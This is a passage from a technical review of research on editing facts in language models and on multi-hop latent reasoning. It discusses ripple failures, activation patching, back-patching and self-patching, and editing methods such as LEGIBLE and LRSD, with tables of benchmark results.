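Together, these experiments make it likely that information about the old fact often survives an edit. They are also evidence against the strictest form of the surface-edit account, in which the edit changes only the final output. In the models edited with ROME and MEMIT, the new object ranked ahead of the old one at the end of the subject's name, many layers before the output, so later computations receive different input than they did before the edit.

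The later layers could still receive a state that strongly favours the word "Rome" but lacks whatever they need to get from Rome to Italy. The early-layer result is therefore compatible with the missed-connection account.

The old fact could survive an edit under either account of how the model stores knowledge. On the isolated-facts account, the model may hold several separate copies of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and the edit overrides only one. On the missed-connection account, the model's connected knowledge may include several routes from the tower to Paris, and the edit blocks only one. Late attention heads that bring back "Paris" would be consistent with both accounts.

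The surface-edit account also needs evidence that the surviving fact causes ripple failures. Holmov and colleagues say that suppression explains why ROME and MEMIT fail to update related facts, but a suppressed fact that plays no part in the model's ordinary computation would not cause those failures. Xie and colleagues tested whether the old answer returns when the model is asked the edited question, but not whether it affects answers to questions about the edit's consequences. If the old answer does affect them, edits that revert easily should also cause more ripple failures, and switching off the late heads should make the model more likely to place the Eiffel Tower in Italy.

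## Combining facts that nobody edited: two-hop questions

A ripple test requires an edited model to combine a new fact with an old one, so we can blame the edit for a failure only if the model could already combine two unedited facts. The unedited models in the benchmarks answered about 40 to 54 percent of two-hop questions, but they may have remembered some of the answers from training text, which often contains direct statements such as "the Eiffel Tower is in France."

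### How often unedited models succeed

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a LessWrong post, uses questions that are unlikely to appear in any text, to rule out remembered answers. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to answer immediately, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent.

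GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of the three-hop ones. Two later models did much better, especially when the prompt added *filler*, a count from 1 to 300 that gives the model more tokens to process but no information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
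| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

The Gemini scores may contain some error because the model has no setting to turn off its written reasoning. The post counts any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but a few replies may have involved hidden reasoning.

Filler leaves the stored facts unchanged, so the extra right answers must come from more computation on the same knowledge. In at least some failures, then, the model has the facts and can connect them. Other failures probably come from weak memory, since Opus 4 reached 52 percent on a subset of better-known facts.

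The models were much better at retrieving two facts side by side than at chaining them. When the question asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent. When it asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, the scores fell to 7.3 and 36.0 percent. The models seem to have trouble using a result they have just computed as the starting point for another lookup.

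A model can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them all. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt had seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. No model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from random guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. By contrast, Opus 4.5 chained two or three facts perfectly when the LessWrong post's prompts listed the facts in tables and repeated the problem. A low two-hop score may therefore reflect a general weakness at chaining facts, which would make it poor evidence of how the model stores them.

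### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed an explanation based on the order of the layers. Take the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Suppose the weights that link Lennon to Ono are in layer 8, but the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 12, when the computation has already passed the layer it needs.

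Biran and colleagues generated 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata. For each model, they discarded prompts it could still answer without the song's name or without the word "performer", since answering those didn't require combining two facts. They then compared the prompts the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

They used a tool called Patchscopes to find out when the bridge entity appears. It inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe an entity. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state contained information about Lennon. This often works in early layers, where the logit lens finds nothing.

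At the last token of "Imagine", the bridge entity was readable in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually became readable later, at the end of the prompt. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer was still readable there in 33 to 65 percent of cases.

Biran and colleagues then tried *back-patching*, a form of activation patching within a single prompt. They recorded a hidden state at a late layer, ran the prompt again, and inserted the state at an earlier layer in the same position. This sends the state through the layers in between a second time. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge first became readable, and the percentage of wrong answers that back-patching corrected at each of two positions.

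| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 | 42 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 | 36 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 | 47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 | 62 |

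The corrections show that many failures don't come from missing knowledge. But a wrong answer counts as corrected if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some corrections may be luck. Testing the same number of random changes would show how many. The timing evidence is also mixed. In three of the six models, the bridge appeared clearly later before wrong answers than before correct ones, but in two others it appeared slightly earlier.

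In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found partial support for the same idea. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is" and compared three candidate answers in 568 cases. The model favoured the correct answer (Leopold) in 52.3 percent of cases, the bridge entity (Maria, Mozart's mother) in 42.4 percent, and Mozart's own spouse in 5.3 percent.

In their analysis, the state at the word "mother" already favours "Maria" in the upper layers. If later tokens draw on that state only around layer 28, the last few layers still retrieve something about Maria's husband, but the copied signal for "Maria" is stronger and determines the answer. This could also explain why Shi's fine-tuned models so often answered bridge questions with the new object itself.

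### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model works through the hops in order, the bridge should become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MQuAKE questions that chain two, three or four facts, keeping only those where the model got both the final answer and every fact in the chain right. Among the cases where both the first bridge and the final answer were readable in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared first in 37.2 percent of two-hop questions, 46.0 percent of three-hop questions and 69.8 percent of four-hop questions.

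Liu and colleagues write that there is no inversion at two hops, but this is true only of the averages. At four hops, the average inversion is also weaker than these percentages suggest. In Llama 3, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge at layer 5.6, but the gap shrank to less than a fifth of a layer after one of their noise filters. In GPT-J, the first bridge still appeared before the answer on average. They also warn that Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers, including common answers such as countries and cities, which could make an answer seem to appear early.

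Still, the result makes a strict sequence unlikely, at least for long chains. Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, in which early MLP layers retrieve many loosely related facts at once, and attention in later layers selects the answer. A model can then reach an answer by following the chain or by associating it directly with the wording of the question. Leaving out minor terms, the probability of the right answer is

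*P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + P(direct) × q*

Here *p₁* to *pₙ* are the chances of retrieving each fact, and *q* is the chance that the direct association gives the right answer. If each retrieval works 80 percent of the time, a chain of two facts succeeds 64 percent of the time and a chain of four succeeds 41 percent, so direct association matters more for longer chains.

To see which route mattered, they disturbed hidden states at different positions. Disturbing early states at the end of the question did more harm than disturbing those at the subject in GPT-J, but less harm in the stronger Llama 3. This fits the idea that weaker models rely more on direct association, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

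On this account, back-patching works because it strengthens an early signal for the right answer, so its success doesn't prove that the model takes the two hops in order. An edit should also have different effects under the two explanations. If a model gets from "Eiffel Tower" to "France" through Paris, changing the tower's location to Rome should change the answer to "Italy", but if it gets to "France" directly, the same edit may leave the answer unchanged. A model could therefore do well on the original two-hop questions and still fail them after an edit, even if it recalls the edited fact perfectly.

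### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Reading an entity from a hidden state doesn't show whether the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) directly changed the intermediate step as Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed a two-hop prompt. The original prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin".

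The researchers first built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million *features*, many of them corresponding to recognisable concepts, replace the MLP neurons. This let them trace how features influenced one another. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". They also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside this two-step path.

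Next, they tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with words that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

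A stored entry linking Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer. Later layers must have used the representation of the state to find the capital, as assumed in the missed-connection account. The second step could still be a separate lookup, with one entry for California's capital and another for Texas's. The experiment shows that the output of one lookup can become the input of the next, which is enough for a ripple effect.

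The example doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as selected successes, and their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. State capitals are also among the best-known facts in American text, so a model has had ample opportunity to learn this particular connection.

### Training models on invented worlds

We don't know whether a two-hop answer appeared in a commercial model's training text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, removed this doubt by training small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, and one friend and one enemy.

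All the people appeared in ordinary biographies, but only half also appeared in sentences that combine two facts. Some of these sentences left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), and others named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's half, so nobody in the other half appeared in these sentences. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first half and tested them on questions about everyone else.

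Without combined sentences, the model answered 97 percent of single-fact questions but only about 1 percent of two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine additions to the training text, including facts written as structured triples. The table shows two-hop accuracy, in percent, for some of them.

| Added training text | People in combined sentences | People never in combined sentences |
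|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the friend out | 54 | 1 |
| Triples that leave the friend out | 71 | 1 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and triples | 76 | 1 |

None of the nine formats helped with people who didn't appear in the combined sentences, and three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone. A Llama-style model of the same size gave similar results.

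This looks much like the isolated-facts account. The combined sentences state facts such as the birthplace of Marcus's friend, so the model may have memorised them as more separate facts. That would explain why sentences that name the friend didn't help, since they never directly link "Marcus's friend" to "Ashford". Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the training created associations for particular people rather than a reusable ability to combine facts.

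They go further and call exposure to combined facts necessary for two-hop reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with 124-million-parameter models and two linking relations. Larger versions, up to 774 million parameters, did no better without combined sentences, but they are still tiny by current standards. The experiment also doesn't show whether ordinary text, which mentions many related facts close together, provides enough exposure.

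### Why the second fact matters more

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines the two facts in a chain separately. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 symbolic facts about 2,000 entities. They used only 95 percent of these facts to build two-hop training questions, so the model learned the other 5 percent only as individual facts. They then tested the model on new combinations of both kinds of fact.

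They also trained a *looped* version, in which the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four. The table shows two-hop accuracy in percent. Its last column is for a looped model trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata.

| Facts that had appeared in two-hop training | Standard model | Looped model | Looped model, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the second | Over 80 | 97 | 98 |
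| Only the first | Near 0 | 97 | 79 |
| Neither | Near 0 | 84 | 66 |

The standard model could answer two-hop questions with an unfamiliar first fact but not with an unfamiliar second one. To find out why, the researchers replaced the layer-5 state for a bridge entity with a state for the same entity from a different fact. If the model represents the entity the same way each time, the replacement shouldn't change the final answer.

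Early in training, the swap usually changed the answer. Later, swaps between facts used in two-hop training stopped changing the answer, at about the same time as the model began to answer new combinations of those facts. Swaps using states from the other facts stopped changing the answer later still, as accuracy improved on chains with an unfamiliar first fact. Replacing the state with noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using that state. Together, these results suggest that the model gradually learned one shared representation for each entity.

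The remaining problem was in the upper layers. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup. Cutting their attention to the earlier position barely affected single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero. The upper layers can do this lookup only for facts they have learned to use as the second hop.

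Looping helps because it gives the upper layers the same weights, and therefore the same facts, as the lower ones. It also brings the bridge entity's middle-layer state close to its state as an input, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about zero in the standard model. The 84 percent accuracy when neither fact had appeared in two-hop training may be too high, since an appendix gives about 60 percent for what seems to be the same setting.

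Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, reached a similar conclusion. Their GPT-2 model learned facts of the form "*a* leads to *b*" and "*b* leads to *c*", but the internal state it formed when producing *b* as an answer didn't work as a replacement for *b* as an input. They added training examples in which the model repeats *b*. This was enough for nearly perfect two-hop accuracy in the simplest version of the task, even though no training example combined two facts. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of relations.

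This counts against the claim that exposure to combined facts is always necessary, but the model may not have been chaining facts at all. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each input token contributes a fixed score to every possible answer. For a question made up of a subject *a* and two relations *r₁* and *r₂*, the score of an answer *c* is

*score(c) = W(a, c) + W(r₁, c) + W(r₂, c)*

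The two relation terms are the same for every subject, so only *W(a, c)* can distinguish one subject's answer from another's. The model can answer correctly only by learning a direct association between *a* and *c*, and the repetition examples help it do so. GPT-2's output scores had a similar structure. If a larger model has learned a shortcut like this, it may still answer *c* after its fact about *b* is changed.

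### Writing an edit into several layers

If a model needs the second fact in its upper layers, editing that fact in an early layer puts the change in the wrong place. He and colleagues tested this with *redundant editing*. They computed a separate ROME edit of the same fact for each of several layers in GPT-J, then loaded all the edited layers into one model.

Moving a single edit from layer 5 to layer 20 raised two-hop accuracy slightly when the edited fact came second, but cut it from 28.3 to 3.3 percent when the edited fact came first. Late edits also do worse on reworded direct questions, which hides part of their benefit. If we divide two-hop accuracy by accuracy on those questions, the ratio for edits to the second fact rises from about 5 percent at layer 5 to 36 percent at layer 20. These results are good evidence that the order of layers matters.

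The results for several layers are harder to interpret. The last column of the table gives the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the model still preferred the original answer.

| Edited layers | Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | Similar subjects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 60.8 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
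| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 38.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Layer order is probably not the whole problem, because placing one copy of the edit in an early layer and one in a late layer gave only 6.4 percent accuracy on questions where the edited fact came second, less than a late edit alone. Accuracy rose with further copies, but so did the damage to other subjects, so better reasoning may not explain the whole gain. A measure of how varied the model's text was also fell by more than half between one copy and six.

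Extra copies also strengthen the new object, which can then outrank the final answer when the edited fact comes first. He and colleagues looked for questions the model would have answered correctly if it had not ranked the first-hop answer higher. These made up 3.2 percent of the questions that the unedited model could otherwise answer, 29.8 percent after an edit to layer 5, and 55.8 percent after edits to six layers. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model would have "Italy" available but answer "Rome".

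### Connections learned case by case

The California experiment contradicts the strict isolated-facts account, and the gains from filler and back-patching are hard to reconcile with it. But models can't use every fact they have learned as a step towards any other. In the controlled studies, a model could recall a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it as a second step, depending on its training. Connections in large models probably vary in the same way, with common routes such as city to country working well and rarer ones hardly at all. The LessWrong post also reports that models are much less successful at combining facts introduced by fine-tuning than facts from pretraining, which is a reason to expect new facts to do worse.

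The Eiffel Tower edit should therefore be one of the easier cases. Models are trained on many sentences that use Rome's location in Italy, so the second step is well practised. We can check this before the edit by asking which country little-known buildings in Rome are in, without naming the city. If the model answers those questions by way of Rome but still puts the edited tower in France, the second step works, and the problem is either what the edit supplies to it or an older direct link between the tower and France. We can't assume the second step works when an edit gives an obscure person an equally obscure employer, because the model may never have learned to get from that employer to any other fact.

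## Replacing the middle entity: tests of where the new fact gets stuck

In fine-tuning experiments, how well a model answers two-hop questions depends heavily on whether the second fact is old or new to it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four language models pairs of facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in.

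### The two-hop curse

The training data contained 693 such pairs. For 450 of them, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, to show the models the task. The other 243 were used to test the models on the same kind of question. All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. An earlier title of the paper called this the *two-hop curse*.

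One of two remedies Balesni and colleagues tried on Llama 3 8B was to train the first fact of each pair into only the lower layers and the second into only the higher layers, so that the model would retrieve them in the right order. This barely helped, so layer order is unlikely to be the whole problem. If it were, random placement would put about half the pairs in the right order, and the model should have answered about half the questions correctly without any remedy.

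The second remedy trained the model to form the bridge entity in a middle layer, at the end of the phrase that describes it. One version, the *logit-lens loss*, required the hidden state there to predict the entity's name as the next word. The other, the *embed-lens loss*, required it to resemble the model's input vector for that name. The model learned to do this for the questions it was trained on but not for new ones, and two-hop accuracy did not improve.

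The results were better when only the first fact was new. After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, the model could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Llama 3 8B answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly, although it could recall about 65 percent of the second facts. Some of those correct answers were guesses. When Shi reran a slightly larger version of the benchmark, the model scored 8 percent before it learned any of the new facts and 17 percent afterwards.

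Balesni and colleagues suggest that learning who Russ's spouse is prepares the model to use "Hay" only as an output, but finding Hay's birthplace requires using "Hay" as an input. They left this as a hypothesis.

### Putting the right entity in the middle

Shi tested the idea on edits to real facts, using 213 MQuAKE questions in which an edited fact is followed by an unedited one. One edit makes Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, and the question asks for the official language of her country of citizenship. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered "Latvia", and one trained with CaKE's practice questions answered "Russian".

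Fine-tuned models produced the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time, and the unedited models already produced 86 to 91 percent of the second facts. A model that could combine any two facts it can produce would therefore answer at least 83 percent of the questions correctly. The fine-tuned models answered only about 30 percent correctly, compared with 51 to 54 percent for the unedited models with their original facts.

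To see what was missing, Shi used activation patching at the *bridge position*, the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. Shi ran the unedited model on the neutral sentence "This is about Latvia" and saved its hidden state at "Latvia" from an earlier or middle layer. Shi then ran the edited model on the question about Lipnitskaya, replacing only its hidden state at the bridge position in the same layer with the saved one.

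On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 percent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54 or 55 percent. The table gives the results for all three models, in percent. These scores are a little lower than those above because they are based on one wording of each question, while those above count a correct answer to either of two wordings.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
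| Fine-tuned models, new entity inserted | 54–55 | 35–45 | 45–51 |
| Unedited model, original facts, nothing inserted | 51 | 43 | 45 |
| Unedited model, entity inserted | 68 | 57 | 58 |

The choice of entity matters, since inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. Shi also ran the test in reverse, on models trained so that the bridge position already held the new entity. Putting the old entity back lowered their accuracy from 51–53 percent to 12–31 percent.

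Fine-tuning seems to damage the second step, though its failure to supply the bridge is a much larger problem. The insertion brings edited models to about the level that unedited models reach with their own facts, but the same insertion works 7 to 22 points better in an unedited model. Shi's conclusion that the second step is intact after fine-tuning and only the bridge is wrong is therefore slightly too strong.

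The layer at which the entity is inserted also matters. In separate tests on the unedited Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, insertion worked best between layers 2 and 10 and failed in late layers. To find when the bridge position is no longer needed, Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to it from a given layer onwards. Blocking from layer 24 preserved 99 percent of the correct answers, so the information needed for the answer had already reached later tokens by then.

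Fine-tuning hardly moves the bridge state towards the new entity in these layers. Shi measured the squared distance between the state and the new entity's vector, divided by the vector's squared length, so zero is a perfect match. At layer 24, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning. The state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 percent of questions before the edit and 38 percent afterwards. The 23 percent suggests the measure is noisy, because an unedited model has no reason to favour the new entity.

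### Training the bridge state directly

If the wrong bridge state causes the failure, training the model to form the right one should fix it. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, does this by adding two terms to ordinary fine-tuning:

*L = L(text) + w × (L(read) + L(keep))*

- **L(text)** is the usual fine-tuning loss on the edit sentence and six paraphrases. It makes the model say "Latvia".
- **L(read)** is *‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²*. Here *h* is the edited model's hidden state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and *e* is the unedited model's state for "Latvia" in "This is about Latvia". The loss averages over four descriptions, which the model helps to write.
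- **L(keep)** applies the same kind of distance to three other people, comparing the edited model's state with the unedited model's. It discourages the edit from changing everyone's citizenship.

The weight *w* is 3. Both states come from the layer where the model finishes using the bridge, which is layer 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

After LEGIBLE, the median distance at layer 24 fell to 0.16. The remaining difference was 40 percent as long as the target vector, compared with 89 percent after plain fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of bridge questions each model answered and the percentage of known facts it still got right for the same relation but other subjects.

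| | Qwen2.5: bridge | Llama-3: bridge | Qwen3: bridge | Qwen2.5: kept | Llama-3: kept | Qwen3: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42 | 26 | 33 |
| Logit-lens loss | 29 | 26 | 30 | 41 | 16 | 38 |
| Embed-lens loss | 26 | 15 | 20 | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | 98 | 99 | 93 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 66 | 46 | 62 |

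Models edited with LEGIBLE used the new facts more successfully than the unedited models used the facts they already had. This was also true of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 78 percent with LEGIBLE and 61 percent unedited. The scoring was lenient because a short reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. Under a stricter rule that also rejected replies naming the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 45 to 53 percent and the unedited models 30 to 37 percent. About a quarter of the test questions contained a description from training word for word, but LEGIBLE did about as well on the rest, so memorised phrasing doesn't explain the gain.

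LEGIBLE still damages other knowledge. After an edit, between a third and just over half of the known facts about other subjects were wrong. AlphaEdit preserves almost all of these facts but fails when the edited subject is the middle entity, which the question does not name. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an editing method must also change deeper layers in such cases.

On the benchmark that mixes new and old facts, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3's score from 17 to 49 percent, compared with 67 percent when the question names the real entity. Shi describes this as lifting the two-hop curse, but LEGIBLE has been tested only when the second fact comes from pretraining, not in the harder case where both facts are new.

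### Changing only the target

LEGIBLE's advantage might come from an extra loss in the middle layers rather than from the particular target state. To test this, Shi replaced only the target *e* and kept the layer, weight, descriptions and *L(keep)* the same. The table gives the range of bridge-question accuracy across the three models, in percent.

| Target for the bridge state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
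| The model's state when it reads the new entity (LEGIBLE) | 62–71 |
| The state just before the model repeats the entity's name from the prompt | 49–67 |
| The model's own bridge state when the prompt contains the new fact | 25–32 |
| The vector for the entity's name as an input word | 25–27 |
| The vector that makes the model output the entity's name | 22–23 |
| The state for an unrelated entity | 15–23 |

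The vector for outputting the name did worse than plain fine-tuning. This supports the distinction Balesni and colleagues proposed, although the input-word vector also failed. The richer state that the model builds after processing the name through many layers seems to be what works.

The result for a prompt containing the new fact is harder to explain, because models often answer ripple questions correctly with such prompts. The model may take "Latvia" directly from the prompt and never need to form it at the bridge position. If so, in-context editing avoids the step that fails after fine-tuning, and its success is weak evidence about whether that step works.

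Shi also compared editing methods by the share of relevant layers in which the bridge state was closer to the new entity than to the old one. On Qwen2.5-7B, this share correlated at 0.95 with bridge-question accuracy across 18 trained variants. On the other two models, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.89 across 14 variants. These figures probably overstate the relationship, because many variants are versions of LEGIBLE with different weights or targets, and LEGIBLE directly optimises the distance to the new entity.

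Two other comparisons are more convincing. The first covers methods that don't train the bridge to resemble the new entity in this way, including plain fine-tuning. With these methods, models answered 36 to 45 percent of the questions whose bridge state favoured the new entity in most layers, and 14 to 24 percent of the others. The second compares AlphaEdit, which has no loss at the bridge position, with a weak version of LEGIBLE. The bridge state favoured the new entity in 68 percent of layers with AlphaEdit and 67 percent with LEGIBLE, and the models answered 53 and 51 percent of the questions. But fine-tuned models still failed more than half of the questions whose bridge state favoured the new entity, so such a state often isn't enough.

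### Moving the model's own states between layers

Shi's patch uses a state from the unedited model. Dai and colleagues asked whether the fine-tuned model already has a usable state of its own. They fine-tuned models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models could recall at most 6 percent of these facts beforehand. In one example, a model is fine-tuned on two facts, that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets this gene. It then has to name a drug that targets the genes embryos express. Both facts are new to the model, unlike in Shi's MQuAKE tests.

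They describe a *knowing–using gap* in both timing and accuracy. The model recalls the facts well before it can use them, and it often never learns to use them. For example, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the facts behind one chained question at a time, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The model recalled the facts after an average of 10.9 passes through the data. In the runs where it learned to answer the chained question reliably, it did so after an average of 16.9 passes. Only 33 percent of all runs gave the right answer by the end of training.

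The gap was much wider when a model learned 1,000 facts together. Qwen2.5-7B then recalled 99.6 percent of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4 percent of the chained questions. Qwen2.5-3B's scores stayed low whether it learned 100 facts or 10,000.

To look for usable states, they developed *self-patching*, which works in four steps:

1. The model reads the chained question, and the researchers save its hidden states at the name of the first entity ("embryo") in one layer.
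2. The model reads the question again, with those states inserted at the same name in a different layer.
3. The researchers check whether the model now gives the right answer.
4. They repeat this for every pair of layers, and in some experiments throughout training.

This resembles the back-patching of unedited models, but it moves states to both earlier and later layers and follows the changes during training. In the Qwen2.5-7B runs that eventually succeeded, when the model had only just memorised the facts, patching between some pair of layers already fully restored the answer in 63 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent answered correctly without patching. As training continued, more pairs worked, until the model could answer without patching. In failed runs, the number of working pairs stopped growing too early. Dai and colleagues suggest that once a model recalls its training facts,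 the loss is too small to drive much further change.

For the model trained on 1,000 facts, self-patching raised accuracy on chained questions from 12.4 to 50.4 percent. Across six models and both databases, it raised accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are upper bounds, because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A 28-layer model has 756 pairs of different layers. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the answer by luck, 53 percent of failures would appear fixed. The attempts are far from independent, so the effect of luck is probably much smaller, but it could still be substantial.

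The main control doesn't rule out luck. Inserting states from an unrelated question raised accuracy only to 19.4 percent, but the control copied each state into the same layer it came from, which gave it 28 chances to succeed instead of 756. Comparing token positions is more useful. In about 500 runs that had memorised the facts but never answered the chained question, patching at the first entity's name worked in 64.1 percent of cases, against 13.6 percent at a random position. If the search was equally wide at both positions, luck can't explain most of the improvement.

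The useful states came from both early and late layers and worked when moved to the middle. The late states fit the idea that the model forms the bridge too late, but the early ones don't, since moving them to the middle skips computation instead of repeating it. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the facts in its early and late layers and doesn't bring them to the layers that do the reasoning.

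### A training remedy that does not transfer

They built a training method from this result, called *layer-wise representation self-distillation*, or LRSD. While the model learns each single fact, an extra loss pulls the subject's state in a middle layer towards its state in a later one:

*L(LRSD) = ‖h(middle) − h(late)‖² / ‖h(late)‖²*

The late state stays fixed when the loss is applied, so only the middle state moves towards it. LRSD raised accuracy on chained questions from 8.5 to 16.6 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6 to 18.7 percent in Qwen2.5-3B. The gains were smaller in two Llama models, at 1.7 and 2.5 points. All these scores are far below what self-patching reached in the same models.

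One of their pilot results casts some doubt on the explanation that LRSD helps by bringing knowledge from late layers to the middle. In Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2 to 15.3 percent, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9. If the explanation were right, the direction should matter more. Perhaps LRSD helps partly by making the layers more alike.

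In Shi's tests, LRSD did worse than plain fine-tuning. The three models answered 23, 11 and 25 percent of the bridge questions correctly after LRSD, compared with about 30 percent after fine-tuning. After an LRSD edit, Llama-3 also got only 7 percent of the unrelated facts it had previously known right, compared with 65 percent after fine-tuning. This damage makes the result a poor test of whether moving knowledge to the middle would help. Shi used only the stronger of the two loss weights that Dai and colleagues had tried, and tested larger models with one edit at a time.

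The tasks also differ in what the second step requires. In Shi's example, the model learned during pretraining that Latvians speak Latvian, and it has probably had practice using Latvia as the middle of a chain. In the biomedical example, it has only just learned which drug targets the gene.

The small-model experiments showed that a model may be unable to use a fact as the second step in a chain unless it has practised using it there. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found this even for facts that the model had practised as the first step. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the researchers trained only the upper layers, presenting each fact as a pair of hidden states instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on chains with an unpractised second fact. LEGIBLE instead changes what the first fact supplies and leaves the second fact alone.

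Shi finds, as do Dai and colleagues, that a fine-tuned model can answer many more questions once the right state is in the right place. They disagree about where that state comes from. Dai and colleagues find it elsewhere in the edited model, at the subject's name, whereas Shi finds that the phrase describing the bridge never comes to represent the new entity. Both findings could be true if the new fact is available at the name but doesn't reach that phrase.

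### What practice questions repair

If a fine-tuned model can't use a new fact, an obvious response is to train it on questions that require the fact. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) based their training data on a study of how unedited models answer two-hop questions, such as what currency is used in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. They replaced the model's representation of France at the end of the question with one of China and checked whether the answer changed to the renminbi. Such replacements worked in 85 percent of cases in Llama-3-8B and 97 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. This extends the Dallas and Oakland result to many more questions and to open models.

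When the models failed, Yao and colleagues often could not detect the middle entity at the end of the question. In Llama-3, they detected it there in 68 percent of questions the model answered correctly, compared with 18 percent for chains whose second fact the model never managed to use with any first fact.

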